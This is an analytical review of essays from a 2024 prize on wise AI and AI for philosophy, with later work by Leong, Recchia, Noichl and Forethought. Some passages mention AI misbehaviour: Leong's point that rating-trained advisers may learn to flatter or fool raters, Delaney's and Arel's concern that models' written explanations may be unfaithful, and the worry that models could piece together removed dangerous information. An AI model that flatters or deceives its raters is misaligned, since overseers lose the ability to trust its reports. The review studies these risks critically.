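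Nguyen complained that Ruthenis stated many claims without arguing for them, drew conclusions that didn't follow, and made little effort to relate his ideas to existing literature. Saad thought Ruthenis theorized about philosophy without showing much familiarity with its history or practice, and without enough concern about the risk of doing so. Both were judging the draft that Ruthenis later revised. Their criticisms are a good reason not to treat the formula as an established result, though they don't refute it.

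### Ruthenis on second-guessing your own rules

Ruthenis defines wisdom separately, as heuristics about heuristics. An ordinary planning rule works backward from a result you want to an action that would cause it. A wise heuristic takes such a rule as input and outputs a prediction of what will happen if you follow it. He writes an ordinary rule as Y → X, where X causes Y, and a wise one as (Y → X) → Y.

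His clearest example is staying up with a book before an early appointment. At one in the morning you reason that another fifteen minutes won't matter, which is true. You reason the same way after every chapter until it is 6:40. The next week, a wise person remembers where this reasoning led, distrusts it, and goes to bed. In another example, a pacifist is offered a million dollars for each pill they take, and each pill makes them 1% more willing to kill. They plan to stop at ten. But when they decide about the eleventh, they will be 10% more willing to kill and may see no reason to stop.

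Manley preferred Ruthenis's definition to Laine's account. GPT-1, an early language model, was made entirely of amortized optimization but wasn't wise, and people can sometimes reach a wise conclusion by explicit reasoning with no inheritance involved. Ruthenis's definition allows for both. He admits that parts of the formal version are shaky, especially where he applies it to interpreting evidence, but his definition is the most usable one in these essays. Someone could give a model a decision rule that looks sensible in each case and test whether the model predicts the damage from using the rule a hundred times.

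He makes a bolder claim about automation, arguing that any artificial general intelligence would become both wise and philosophically competent, because new concepts make planning more efficient and second-guessing makes it more accurate. The part about philosophy follows partly from his definition of such a system as one that can discover new abstractions in any environment that has them. The argument is also weaker where Manley's point about evidence applies, because a system that needs good physics will get feedback from the world when its concepts are bad, while one with a bad theory of consciousness may never find out.

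Ruthenis still thinks human operators could cause a disaster. If they tell such a system to solve world hunger, it might carry out the plan they have in mind, carry out the one they would choose after more thought, or tell them they are too confused to give the order. He says a system that obeys the surface meaning of commands would fully understand the command but have no reason to question whether it was wise. Designers would need some philosophical competence of their own to see the problem and build something different.

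He was very skeptical that language models could contribute to philosophy on their own, because in his view they apply concepts that humans have already worked out. He put his hopes in mathematical research on abstraction. The journal article that Claude mostly wrote this year doesn't settle whether a model can find a new way of looking at a problem, because a human supplied the thesis.

### Delaney against wise AI

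In *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, Oscar Delaney rejects the competition's definition of wisdom as thinking that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. He thinks it sounds like a description of military generals and logistics experts, and is too close to good thinking in general. He proposes defining wisdom instead as "the ability to intuitively form good views about important topics".

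Delaney compares wisdom to part of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. One of its neural networks immediately suggests promising moves from the board position, while a separate search works through what would follow. He thinks the network resembles wisdom and the search resembles careful reasoning. The network can't explain its suggestions, and people who explain their own intuitions often invent the reasons afterward. Early advanced AIs may not share our goals, so Delaney wants people to be able to check why an AI recommends something. He would therefore build what he calls a Peter Singer AI, which carefully works out what common moral intuitions imply, before a Dalai Lama AI, whose insights nobody can verify.

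Delaney's conclusion doesn't hold under the competition's definition of wisdom as thinking that avoids large-scale errors. Such thinking can be slow, explicit and easy to check, so an AI could be wise in that sense and meet all of his demands. He partly concedes this, joking that he may be "unreasonably shifting the goalposts".

Delaney's warning about a possible trade-off still holds. If the best way to avoid large errors is often a trained hunch, as Laine's account suggests, developers may have to choose between an AI that is right more often and one whose reasons people can follow. Nguyen wanted Delaney to say more about this. She also thought a fuller essay would have asked what the organizers found appealing about wisdom, and whether a similar property would be worth promoting in AI.

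Delaney's analogy makes the choice less clear-cut than he suggests. He notes that AlphaGo's search would be hopeless without the network, since there are too many possible games to examine. A careful moral reasoner also needs some sense of which considerations are worth examining, and that sense may be no easier to inspect. An argument can also reach a terrible conclusion even if every step looks fine. In a case Ruthenis discusses, simple arithmetic favors killing one healthy person for organs that would save five, but if doctors did this, people would stop going to them. Delaney would leave the final moral judgment to humans, which works only if they notice what the argument left out.

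One commenter translated Delaney's proposal into the terms of language models and said developers should improve faithful written reasoning before they improve what a model can do in a single unexplained step. This is a practical goal, and more useful than arguing about the word "wise". But it requires written reasoning that reflects how the model reached its answer, which Delaney asks for without explaining how to get it.

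### Cross-context deduction

Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel proposed that language models need an ability they called cross-context deduction to do philosophy well. Roughly, this means drawing a conclusion from premises that the model encountered in separate texts. If one training document says that Ann is Bob's mother and another says that Bob is Carl's father, a model with this ability could work out that Ann is Carl's grandmother. They argued that this is probably the hardest kind of inference for language models and is particularly useful in philosophy, and they suggested ways to test for it and train it.

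Nguyen liked the general approach, because it starts with abilities that machine-learning researchers can tell apart and asks which ones are worth improving. Of the essays discussed here, it comes closest to giving an engineer something to do. Manley had three objections to it:

- Popper and von Stengel use "deduction" in two senses. Sometimes they mean reasoning from general claims to particular ones, and sometimes reasoning in which the premises guarantee the conclusion. "Socrates is human, therefore something is human" is deductive only in the sense of a guarantee.
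- They don't show that philosophy is especially deductive. A philosopher can usually put the same argument in a deductive form, with premises that people will dispute, or in an inductive form, with safer premises that only make the conclusion likely.
- "Context" changes its meaning too. For a human it means something like a field or a source of information, and for a language model it means the text the user has supplied. A person who combines ideas from biology and ethics is working across contexts, but both ideas could easily fit in one prompt.

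The confusion about deduction may be fixable. Nguyen reported that the judges had discussed it, and she thought the essay still described an ability that was distinct enough for practical purposes. The other two objections are more serious because they cast doubt on the link to philosophy. If philosophers mainly need to combine ideas from different fields, the special ability matters much less, because a user can put the relevant papers into a single prompt.

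This also makes Nguyen's worry about dangerous capabilities more serious. Connecting facts learned in different places would help a model with almost any kind of research, and might let it piece together dangerous information that its developers had tried to remove from the training data. If Manley is right, the benefit to philosophy is smaller than Popper and von Stengel believed, but the risk is the same.

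Researchers were already studying related abilities. In his talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, the AI researcher Owain Evans discusses how a model might combine facts during training so that it has less to work out when someone asks a question. One of his examples is the reversal curse, in which a model that learned "A is B" failed to infer "B is A". In *Cross-context abduction*, Imran (2024) reported early signs that language models could use facts from earlier training to make inferences about later training examples. Abduction means inferring an explanation, which is a different skill from deduction. Imran warned that he had not yet checked whether the results would replicate. He posted them less than three weeks after the prizes were announced, so the work was probably already under way. This suggests that researchers would have studied such abilities without a philosophy prize.

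### Moral judgment, outsourcing and evolution

Jacob Sparks argued that an AI can make morally correct decisions without doing any moral reasoning, since moral reasoning requires the ability to step back from one's own motives and question them. He thought reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, offered promising tools but would need new ideas of action, reward, value and uncertainty. Nguyen thought his account of morality was well done but not new. She strongly disagreed with his reasons for preferring reinforcement learning to training on examples, and he reframed that part in response.

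Jimmy Alfonso Licon argues that because people have always handed tasks to whoever does them best, philosophers who care about discovering deep truths have a reason to help create artificial philosophers who will eventually surpass them. Saad wanted more academics to engage with this idea, while Nguyen thought people who already knew about the competition would learn nothing new from it. The argument applies only to philosophers who mainly want the truth, since someone who wants to understand a question for themselves gains less by outsourcing it. It also gives little indication of how hard it would be to create artificial philosophers.

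Maria Avramidou wrote about value drift, the possibility that an AI's values will change over time. She used examples from evolution to argue against the claim that competition will inevitably favor selfish AIs, as natural selection is supposed to favor selfish organisms. Nguyen considered the topic important but somewhat outside the contest's scope. She wasn't convinced that the evolutionary arguments were relevant to AI, because Avramidou hadn't examined how closely training or deploying an AI resembles natural selection.

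### Later work

Later research most closely matches Ruthenis's account of wisdom. *Imagining and building wise machines*, an article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, distinguishes strategies for managing a problem from metacognitive strategies, which manage those strategies. Its examples of metacognitive strategies include intellectual humility and seeing things from other people's perspectives. Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell, two prominent AI researchers, are among the coauthors. A summary of the paper was online by 11 November 2024, two weeks after the contest results, so the resemblance is probably not due to the prize's influence. It does suggest that Ruthenis identified something specialists also consider important.

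The only later posts listed as linking to Delaney's essay are the prize announcement, that summary, and an April 2026 essay called *Beyond Human Wisdom*. The summary and the 2026 essay each appeared on two forums, and readers on one forum gave the 2026 essay a score of −11.

Laine's posts under his pen name, L Rudolf L, show that after the wisdom essays he moved on to other subjects, including the economics of advanced AI, on which he wrote a series called *The Intelligence Curse*. The contest's terms included no payment for further work on wisdom.

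## Prize essays that propose or build something

In 2024, the third and fourth prizes and five of the runner-up prizes went to writers who proposed things to train or build. Two of those runners-up, Maximilian Noichl and Paal Kvarberg, had already made prototypes. Work like this is easier to follow up than a definition of wisdom, because you can check two years later whether anyone has built what the writer proposed.

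### Leong's four ways to train a wise adviser

Leong's *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* compares four methods for training an AI to give wise advice. It is mostly bullet points, and Leong calls his ratings "hot-takes", so it works best as a checklist of what could go wrong.

| Approach | What the developer does | What it needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
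| Imitation | Trains a separate model to answer as each of several wise people would | Plenty of good data from each person, and ideally their cooperation | The copies are inaccurate, or the developer copies the wrong people |
| Direct | Trains one model on examples of wise advice and on people's ratings of its answers | Raters who can recognize wisdom | The model learns to please or fool the raters |
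| Principled | Works out what wisdom is, then builds a model that follows those principles | A theory of wisdom | The team never finishes, or its theory has large gaps |
| Scattergun | Trains a model to pick relevant sayings and anecdotes from a fixed list | A good list and users' ratings | The advice is disconnected, and users don't know how to apply it |

Companies already train chatbots with the direct approach, so it is feasible and powerful. But a model that people reward for seeming wise may learn only to seem wise. Leong thinks wisdom is an unusually bad target for this kind of training because people disagree about what it is and because it can take years and many different situations to find out whether advice was good. The wording of a question also tends to reveal what the asker already believes, which makes flattery easy. Even honest ratings can mislead. One person might give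 "be patient" full marks, taking it to mean waiting a day before answering an angry email, while another might read it as a reason to put off seeing a doctor.

Checking whether a particular person would say something is much easier than checking whether it is wise, and imitation requires only the first. Developers can ask the person or, if the person is dead, hold back some of the writings and test whether the model predicts them. Leong would start with a model trained on internet text and fine-tune it (train it further) on serious discussions and published philosophy. He would then train it on everyone the developer considers wise, and then make a separate version for each individual. Living advisers could spell out reasoning they would normally skip, and answer the questions where their copies' predictions were least certain. Users would also see the copies disagree, which Leong hopes would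 stop them from trusting any one copy too much.

These checks test whether a copy is faithful, not whether the person copied has good judgment. Someone with excellent judgment about money may have terrible judgment about AI, and so would a perfect copy. Leong expects imitation to work well in unfamiliar situations because people can invent new principles and several copies could discuss a problem. His argument depends heavily on this expectation, but he has no test to support it. He has a better answer to the complaint that choosing whom to copy is subjective. He points out that developers who use the direct approach also have to choose whose ratings to trust, and that outsiders are less likely to notice that choice.

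Leong also worries about mixing advice from different sources. Warren Buffett may give wise advice about getting rich and the Dalai Lama about spiritual growth, but someone who follows half of each may do badly at both. The direct and scattergun approaches are prone to this because they blend many people's views. A complete theory of wisdom would avoid the problem, but Leong doubts that even fifty years would be enough to produce one. He expects researchers to need several successive theories, each exposing huge blind spots in the one before. If he is right, the essays by Laine and Ruthenis are early steps in a project that won't finish in time.

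In the comments AI Impacts published, Nguyen found the comparison more valuable than Leong's case for imitation, which didn't convince her. She suspected that his bullet points hid gaps in the argument. Leong gave imitation less emphasis when he revised the entry.

### The wisdom explosion

Some AI researchers expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves, each improvement helps them make the next, and they soon far exceed human ability. In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Leong suggests aiming for the same kind of loop with wisdom. He prefers a version in which people and AI systems at several cooperating organizations make one another wiser, rather than one that runs inside a single AI.

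Leong thinks that pursuing an intelligence explosion will most likely end in catastrophe, because powerful AI spreads through open-source releases, publications and espionage, and defenders have to stop every attack. Racing also favors reckless groups, since careful ones need time to work out what to do. He expects wisdom to favor careful groups. Reckless groups would want it less, and they would be worse at developing it because the people in the loop need some wisdom to begin with. If they acquired it anyway, they might see how foolish they had been and stop.

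Leong's proposal depends on a loop in which each gain in wisdom makes the next one easier, and this is its weakest step. He argues that the loop works because wise people are better at telling good advice from bad and at noticing which assumptions to question. He concedes that intelligence is much easier to train, because developers can use a simulator or problems with known answers. He replies that developers could use the same methods for wisdom if they took more care, but he doesn't explain how.

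A self-improvement loop needs a way to tell improvements from other changes. An AI that rewrites a program can run the new version to see whether it is faster. But if a group of advisers slightly overrates some political theory, they will tend to think that people who agree with it are wiser, take more of their advice, and become surer of the theory. To them, this would feel just like becoming wiser. Leong says the group mainly needs to avoid being so ideological that it can't escape a bad idea, but people that ideological rarely know it. Checking predictions against events would catch some of these errors, but slowly.

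Leong also hoped that a wisdom explosion could begin with fairly weak models, because the wisest people aren't all brilliant. He admitted in a footnote that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, made this less likely. The spread of such models since then has weakened this argument further.

### Leong's later projects

After the contest, Leong led a project on wise AI advisers at AI Safety Camp with Chris Cooper, Matt Hampton and Richard Kroon. In 2025 he started a weekly series of posts to share their work and related research. The ERA Fellowship, a research program on AI safety and governance, includes him in *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* with a project called "The Case for Wise AI Advisors". The list doesn't include any output from the project.

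The traceable results are writing about the field, not a trained adviser. They include a summary of the paper on wise machines by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, a list of projects for others to take up, and *Four Quotes on Transformative Technology* (2025). Few readers seem to have responded publicly. The LessWrong link to *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* (2024) received no comments, and neither did the posts just before and after it in the series.

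Leong changed his mind about several things. He still liked imitation but decided it would be arrogant to think he had found the one right path. He now wanted people to work on theory and implementation together, because practical obstacles can ruin a plan that seems sound in theory. He also found funders easier to convince than he had expected, so he moved some of his effort from research to building the field. The prize may have encouraged him, though he was already planning a series of at least seven posts on wise AI when his prize essays appeared.

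### Recchia's datasets

Gabriel Recchia's proposal was less ambitious and has produced more. In *Should we just be building more datasets?*, he suggests collecting examples of thinking skills that help people avoid large errors, then using the examples to train or prompt ordinary language models. He describes four skills:

- **Error detection** means finding false statements and plain mistakes.
- **Detecting misleading arguments** means noticing when every statement is true but the writer has left out facts that point the other way.
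- **Recognizing cumulative errors** means seeing that a long argument has gone wrong somewhere, even if you can't say where.
- **Identifying harmful side effects** means asking who else a plan would affect. A company might plan to buy a certain amount of a rare mineral, which sounds harmless until you learn that this is nearly the whole world's supply and some cancer treatments depend on it.

AI Impacts' summary mentions task decomposition (breaking a large task into smaller ones) where Recchia's published essay mentions side effects. Recchia doesn't develop the idea of task decomposition in the essay.

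Cumulative errors matter a lot in philosophy, where a chain of reasonable-looking steps can lead to an absurd conclusion. Recchia would collect arguments whose flaws leading models miss, work out how a model could at least tell that something had gone wrong, and train it on examples of such checks. For instance, someone who solves an equation for x can substitute the answer back in, and if the two sides don't match, there is a mistake somewhere. With a philosophical argument, one could check whether the conclusion contradicts something the argument relied on earlier.

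Recchia mainly wanted to know whether skill at finding errors transfers from one subject to another. A model might become very good at finding errors in mathematics and logic but stay bad at it in philosophy or economics. People would need to know this before relying on AI to check arguments they couldn't check themselves.

Nguyen liked the direction but thought he hadn't done the hard part. Success would depend on exactly what went into the data, and anyone using his original version would have had to work that out almost from scratch. She also pointed out that he hadn't shown that wisdom can be improved with more data.

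The published essay links to Recchia's own dataset project, released in March 2025. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of long answers to hard questions, with experts' judgments about which answers are flawed and, in most cases, what is wrong with them. The datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, an invented language with a grammar based on logic. One also includes legal questions, but none covers philosophy.

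The work needed a lot of expert time, and the experts often disagreed, which supports Nguyen's point. In one medical dataset, clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, and for 97 of the 319 questions neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer. Two reviewers checked 2,383 sentences from AI-written arguments about surgery for problems and disagreed on about a fifth of them. Even in Lojban, one reviewer rejected both possible answers to 18 of the 48 questions because Lojban speakers disagree about a rule.

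Recchia and colleagues also tested how well people with relevant expertise could do the tasks:

| Material | Correctly said whether it was flawed | Described the same flaw as the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 58% | 34% |
| Legal arguments | 90% | 59% |
| Arguments about whether code works | 92% | 60% |
| Surgical arguments (three clinicians voting) | 91% | 85% |
| Lojban arguments | 92% | 87% |

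In every row, the experts were better at telling that something was wrong than at identifying the error. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, since deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same error takes judgment. The team used a Claude model to make that decision when grading AI systems.

The best of the early-2025 models in the study matched or beat the experts on most of the datasets. Lojban was the clear exception, though newer models may have closed that gap. The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict about a piece of code for the wrong reasons. An expert identified the recorded flaw only 26% of the time, and the models also did badly. Philosophers often face a similar problem when they assess bad arguments for true conclusions.

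The team tested existing models without training any on the data, so the results don't show whether examples from several subjects can teach a general skill. A philosophical dataset would also need flaws that people on both sides of a question can recognize. Manley's complaint that Popper and von Stengel used "deduction" in two senses would be a good entry, because a reader can check it without sharing his other views. A note calling a premise about animal suffering false would be a bad one, because other philosophers would accept the premise. Training on entries like Manley's might make a model better at catching confused reasoning, but it wouldn't teach the model which disputed premises are true.

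The prize didn't cause this project, which was already under way in May 2024, two months before the contest closed. That month, the team was using Google results to rule out medical questions whose answers were too easy to find. The work continued after the contest, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) published *FindTheFlaws* in the proceedings of AAAI, a major AI conference, in March 2026.

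### Mapping the philosophical literature

In *Philosophy's Digital Future*, Richard Yetter Chappell proposed that an AI map every paper in PhilPapers, a large online index of philosophy, by what it contributes and which papers it cites. According to AI Impacts' summary, the resulting "PhilMap" would show where the main disagreements in a debate lie and which objections nobody has answered. Philosophers could then earn credit for filling real gaps in the literature rather than for getting papers past journal referees.

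He also thought philosophers should publish papers first and review them afterward, since publishing online costs little. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, found both arguments sound. He added that formal reviews might be unnecessary, because any later paper that responds to the first serves as a review.

Noichl, in *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, built a small version of such a map. He doubted that the language models of 2024 could produce interesting philosophy on their own, but he thought they could already handle moderately difficult reading tasks thousands of times over. His pilot had four stages:

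1. He gathered open-access papers on the philosophy of AI from PhilArchive, an online archive, and added articles from ten respected journals over the past 20 years that mentioned artificial intelligence, machine learning or deep learning. After he removed unusable texts, such as bad scans and papers that weren't philosophy, 1,025 remained.
2. A language model called GLiNER searched each paper for phrases that might name a philosophical position or argument.
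3. GPT-4o read the papers with those phrases as suggestions. For each position it found, it recorded a name, a definition taken from the text, a score from −1 (the author argues against it) to 1 (the author argues for it), and the passage that showed this. It found 6,059 distinct positions.
4. Noichl's software linked papers on similar subjects and papers that took similar sides, then drew a map with linked papers close together. Papers on the same subject with opposing views ended up in separate groups nearby.

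The map put philosophy of mind, the moral status of AI, and AI's effects on society in separate areas. It also separated supporters from opponents of the Chinese room argument, John Searle's argument that a computer could manipulate symbols correctly without understanding them.

Noichl acknowledges that the first pass was weak, with GLiNER flagging phrases like "moderate defense" and "schools of thought" as possible positions. GPT-4o was meant to do better, but he gives no error rate for it. He concludes that language models can "reliably" turn large amounts of philosophy into structured data, but the pilot can't show this without a comparison against human readers.

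A sensible-looking map is weak evidence of this, because programs can group papers by subject without identifying anyone's position. Noichl's *The structure of recent philosophy (II)* had used about fifty thousand database records to study how the whole field is organized. The pilot's main advance was scoring which side each author took. A few philosophers could check a random hundred of those scores in a day or two.

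The pilot also doesn't show which objections have been answered, the feature that would make PhilMap most useful. Knowing that one paper attacks the Chinese room argument and another defends it doesn't tell you whether the second answers the first's objection. A program would have to match each objection with the replies to it and judge whether any of them succeeds, which requires doing philosophy. So the two proposals differ in difficulty more than they seem to, and success with Noichl's map is little evidence that the harder parts of Yetter Chappell's would work.

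Noichl wrote that an article and the code would be available soon, as part of his doctorate at Utrecht University. As of October 2025, his author page on PhilSci Archive, a preprint server for philosophy of science, listed two papers, from 2019 and 2023, and nothing on the pilot. He may have published the work elsewhere, but there is no clear record of it.

Other people have built tools for similar purposes. Daily Nous' *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* introduces PhilLit, a tool meant to give philosophers an overview of an unfamiliar topic, and says that PhilPapers offers papers "but no map of the debate". *Latent Space Ontology* maps 1,000 philosophers by how similar their ideas are, using GPT-5.4 to write a profile of each. These projects suggest that the demand Yetter Chappell described is real, though his full PhilMap remains a proposal.

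### Kvarberg on arguments as networks

Paal Fredrik S. Kvarberg's *The Web of Belief* concerns the structure of individual arguments. He proposes representing them as Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that give each statement a probability and use arrows to show which statements depend directly on which. Suppose someone argues that the law should require fish farms to stun fish before killing them, because fish feel pain. A network could represent the argument like this:

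1. **List the statements.** Let H be "fish feel pain", E be "a painkiller makes injured fish behave normally again", and C be "the law should require stunning".
2. **Draw the arrows.** One goes from H to E, because pain would help explain the result. Another goes from H to C, because the case for the law depends on whether fish feel pain.
3. **Add probabilities.** Say H starts at 50%. E has an 80% chance of being true if fish feel pain and a 20% chance if they don't. C has a 90% chance of being right if fish feel pain and a 10% chance if they don't.
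4. **Enter the evidence.** An experiment finds that E is true, so the probability of H rises to 80%:

P(H | E) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

5. **Update the conclusion.** The probability of C rises from 50% to 74%:

P(C | E) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The diagram helps prevent double counting. If a second article describes the same experiment, a careless reader might update again and become 94% sure that fish feel pain. In a properly drawn diagram, both articles connect to a single experiment, so the second article doesn't change your estimate once you know the experiment's result.

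It can also show people what they disagree about. Another person might accept everything about the fish but think the law has only a 40% chance of being right even if fish feel pain, which would make their final figure 34%. The two can then see that they disagree about ethics or policy, and that more experiments on fish probably won't settle the dispute.

Kvarberg acknowledges that these networks are daunting for beginners. They also grow quickly, since a statement that depends on ten others, each true or false, can need 1,024 probabilities. He wants AI to help people build and update the networks, for example by linking evidence to the theoretical claims it supports. Users could then ask what supports a key premise.

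He would judge beliefs by whether they are intelligible, accurate and consistent. The arithmetic helps with consistency, but it can't make the conclusion accurate if the inputs are wrong. Nobody can measure the 90% in the example, and an AI that filled in hundreds of plausible numbers could make a guess seem more rigorous than it is.

Kvarberg had built prototypes and run experiments with them. Nguyen praised him for this but doubted his tool's impact. The AI Impacts announcement doesn't describe the designs or the results, so it gives no evidence that the tool helped anyone reason better. There is no traceable later version.

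### Advice for governments and research organizations

Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley wanted institutions that advise governments, such as the research organization RAND, to start building wise AI decision-support systems. These would answer the questions officials asked and also the ones they should have asked. At first the systems might mostly summarize and clarify what human experts think. Later they might guide and reframe the experts' discussions, and eventually they might largely replace those discussions.

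Officials could check a summary by asking the experts whether it was fair. A system that had replaced the experts would be much harder to check, because officials would have nobody independent to ask. Nguyen agreed that governments should adopt cheap tools for improving their beliefs and decisions, and she liked the discussion of what data was available. But she didn't think the proposal was concrete enough to make such a tool much easier to build.

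Jordan Arel proposes a research organization that would use AI workflows to study threats to humanity's survival. In these workflows, a language model carries out a task as a series of simpler steps. As the workflows improved, they would take over more of the organization's research, including research on how to make AI wiser. The organization could also start projects based on what it learned. In a companion essay, *Designing Artificial Wisdom: GitWise and AlphaWise*, Arel describes AI coaches for wisdom, including a bot that would help people or governments imagine how a plan might fail before they carry it out.

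Arel considered the workflows unusually easy to inspect because every step outside the model would be in ordinary language. People could read what passed from one step to the next, but the model's explanations could still be unfaithful, a problem Delaney's proposal also faces. Nguyen thought the scheme was reasonable but fairly vague and not very new. No successor to either Arel's organization or the government adviser can be traced.

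## Research at Forethought and similar groups

The essay contest did not settle Cotton-Barratt's own question of whether good reasoning tools will arrive on their own as AI improves or need someone to push for them. He returned to it in a 2025 paper with Lizka Vaintrob for Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit that studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. They argued that outsiders can make useful AI tools arrive sooner, and Forethought has since published rough designs for nineteen such tools.

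### Forethought's size and priorities

Private donors fund Forethought's work, according to its *About us* page. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a basic 2026 budget of $4.1 million, enough for about 13 full-time staff, and a larger one of $5.1 million, enough for about 16. The basic budget is 164 times the total for the 2024 essay prizes. Longview and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) have both evaluated Forethought and recommend it to donors.

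Tools for reasoning are a minor part of Forethought's work. Its homepage, *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, features five works, one of which is the paper on AI tools. Reasoning tools weren't among the group's likely research topics for 2026, which were the character of AI systems, coups carried out with AI, how to reach a very good future, deals with AIs, and the governance of space. The work on character overlaps with philosophy because it includes how AIs should approach ethical reasoning. The budget separates staff, program expenses and overhead, so it doesn't show spending on reasoning tools. By October 2026, neither Vaintrob nor Cotton-Barratt was on the group's team list.

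### How outsiders could bring a tool forward

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) covers three kinds of application. Epistemic tools, such as AI forecasters and fact-checkers, help people anticipate events. Coordination tools help groups reach agreements and keep them, for example by negotiating for each side without revealing its secrets. Risk-targeted tools address a single danger, such as a new pandemic virus. AI for philosophy counts as an epistemic tool, whether it helps people with moral reflection or works on hard questions directly.

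General AI progress limits all of these. For example, nobody can build a good negotiating assistant until some model can follow a negotiation. Even then, the assistant may not appear, because it also needs other things, which outsiders can work on in advance.

An AI application may lack training data or a way to grade its output. Outsiders can collect examples, write a benchmark, or offer a prize for a better one. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting identified errors to help train AI that keeps people from making big mistakes. Recchia's team released something similar the same month, and it took a lot of experts' time to produce.

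A tool may also need scaffolding, the software around a model that splits up tasks, gives the model documents and checks its work. The next model may make this software obsolete, but building it can still be worthwhile if the improvement comes at a critical time, or if the tool produces data that helps train its successors.

Computing power will matter more as AI systems do more of the research, because whoever allocates it will largely decide which tools improve. Outsiders can try to persuade AI companies and governments to use some of it for protective tools. A tool that works may still have no users. It may then need a better interface, a trusted brand, stronger privacy protection, or an institution ready to adopt it.

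Most of this applies only partly to philosophy. Automated grading is especially powerful because it lets a system improve quickly, as AlphaGo did by playing against itself, but nobody can automatically grade a theory of consciousness. Better scaffolding and interfaces would still improve tools that organize what philosophers have written.

### Why a few months might matter

Suppose AI could screen laboratory orders for dangerous viruses from month 16, but laboratories take six months to adopt the screening, so it starts in month 22. If AI makes such viruses much easier to design in month 20, the world goes two months without this screening when it is needed. Preparing the software and the laboratories in advance might cut the delay to three months, so that screening starts in month 19, before the viruses become easier to design.

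Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's argument relies on being able to change the order in which AI abilities arrive. They also point out that when AI improves quickly, a tool that lags a few months behind the best models may be much weaker than it could be. Builders can often act alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology may require rivals to agree.

Getting a protective tool three months sooner changes whether it arrives before the danger only if the danger arrives within those three months. If the danger were equally likely to arrive in any month of the next five years, the chance of that would be 5%. That chance could be well worth paying for if the danger is a pandemic, but this reasoning favors tools that protect against something specific. A philosophy tool is not aimed at any obvious danger like this. Its deadline would be a decision that is hard to reverse, such as a law on the rights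 of AI systems.

The paper recommends that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk (human extinction and comparable catastrophes) focus on AI tools now, and suggests that more than half could reasonably do so later. These figures are judgments. Forethought left the tools off its list of likely topics for the following year.

### Would companies build them anyway?

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept much of this objection. They find it hard to imagine speeding up the arrival of an important tool by decades, and they expect a gain of only weeks or months for tools that are obviously profitable or fashionable. But markets take time, and investors are putting a lot of money into AI because there are more good opportunities than people pursuing them. For tools that are hard to envision or that few customers would pay for, they think outsiders might gain many months or even years.

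This reply is strongest when the benefits are spread across many people. No single customer, for example, has much reason to pay for more honest politicians. The reply is weaker for forecasting and information security, which they also recommend, because companies already want both. A hedge fund will pay for better forecasts. Their estimates come from general reasoning about markets, and a funder would learn more from a case in which someone measured how much sooner a tool arrived.

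### Nineteen sketches

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) groups the proposed tools under five aims:

| Group | What the tools would do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Collective epistemics | Make it easy to see what is trustworthy | Context notes on misleading posts, track records for public figures |
| "Angels-on-the-shoulder" | Help individuals make decisions they will later endorse | A Socratic coach, a warning before you do something you may regret |
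| Strategic awareness | Show people what is going on around them | Expert-level forecasts on demand, scenario planning |
| Coordination | Help groups agree faster and more cheaply | Automated negotiation, introductions between people who should meet |
| Assurance and privacy | Let people check promises without exposing secrets | A neutral arbitrator, confidential monitoring of agreements |

The Socratic coach would help people understand themselves and handle tricky situations, which makes it the closest on the list to a philosophy tool. Most of the others would help people avoid large errors, which the contest called wisdom.

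Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes the five collective-epistemics tools in detail. One would extend Community Notes, the system on the social network X that shows a correction under a post only if readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. Bots already write some of these notes. Forethought estimates that using an AI to handle a typical post would cost 1 to 10 cents, which is cheap if thousands of people read the post. Another tool would trace any claim back through its citations to the original evidence and score each link along the way.

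Reliability tracking would score public figures on their past statements. The software would collect the statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and check each against sources or later events. For a vague statement, Forethought would average the score over its plausible meanings. On controversial subjects, users could choose which sources to trust. This would make the tool easier to accept, but two people who trust different sources might see opposite ratings for the same politician, and the tool would then do little to settle whom to believe.

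### One tool from input to output

Rhetoric highlighting would mark sentences that persuade by misleading. Suppose an article contains the sentence "A Norwegian trial proved that this reading app doubles test scores, so only a coward would keep it out of schools." The software would handle it in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into claims, including unstated ones. Here the writer claims that a trial proved a doubling and that opponents are cowards, and assumes that the result would carry over to other schools.
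2. It fetches the trial and other background. Say the trial involved 60 children, whose scores rose by 8%.
3. It runs classifiers, which are programs trained to recognize particular kinds of problem. They find a misrepresented source and emotionally loaded language.
4. It judges how serious each problem is. The false number matters more than the insult.
5. It chooses what to show. The reader sees a highlight on "doubles", a one-line explanation, and a link to the relevant passage in the trial. If the article is full of insults, the software might not mark this one.

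Writers could run the same software on their own drafts to catch claims that readers might misunderstand.

Each step can fail. If the software fetches the wrong Norwegian trial, its warning will be wrong even if the rest of its reasoning is flawless. If the first three steps each succeed 90% of the time, independently, all three succeed only 73% of the time. By Forethought's figures, a person reads about 600 sentences an hour, so a tool that wrongly flagged 2% of sound sentences would raise about a dozen false alarms an hour. Readers might soon ignore the tool or, worse, distrust good articles.

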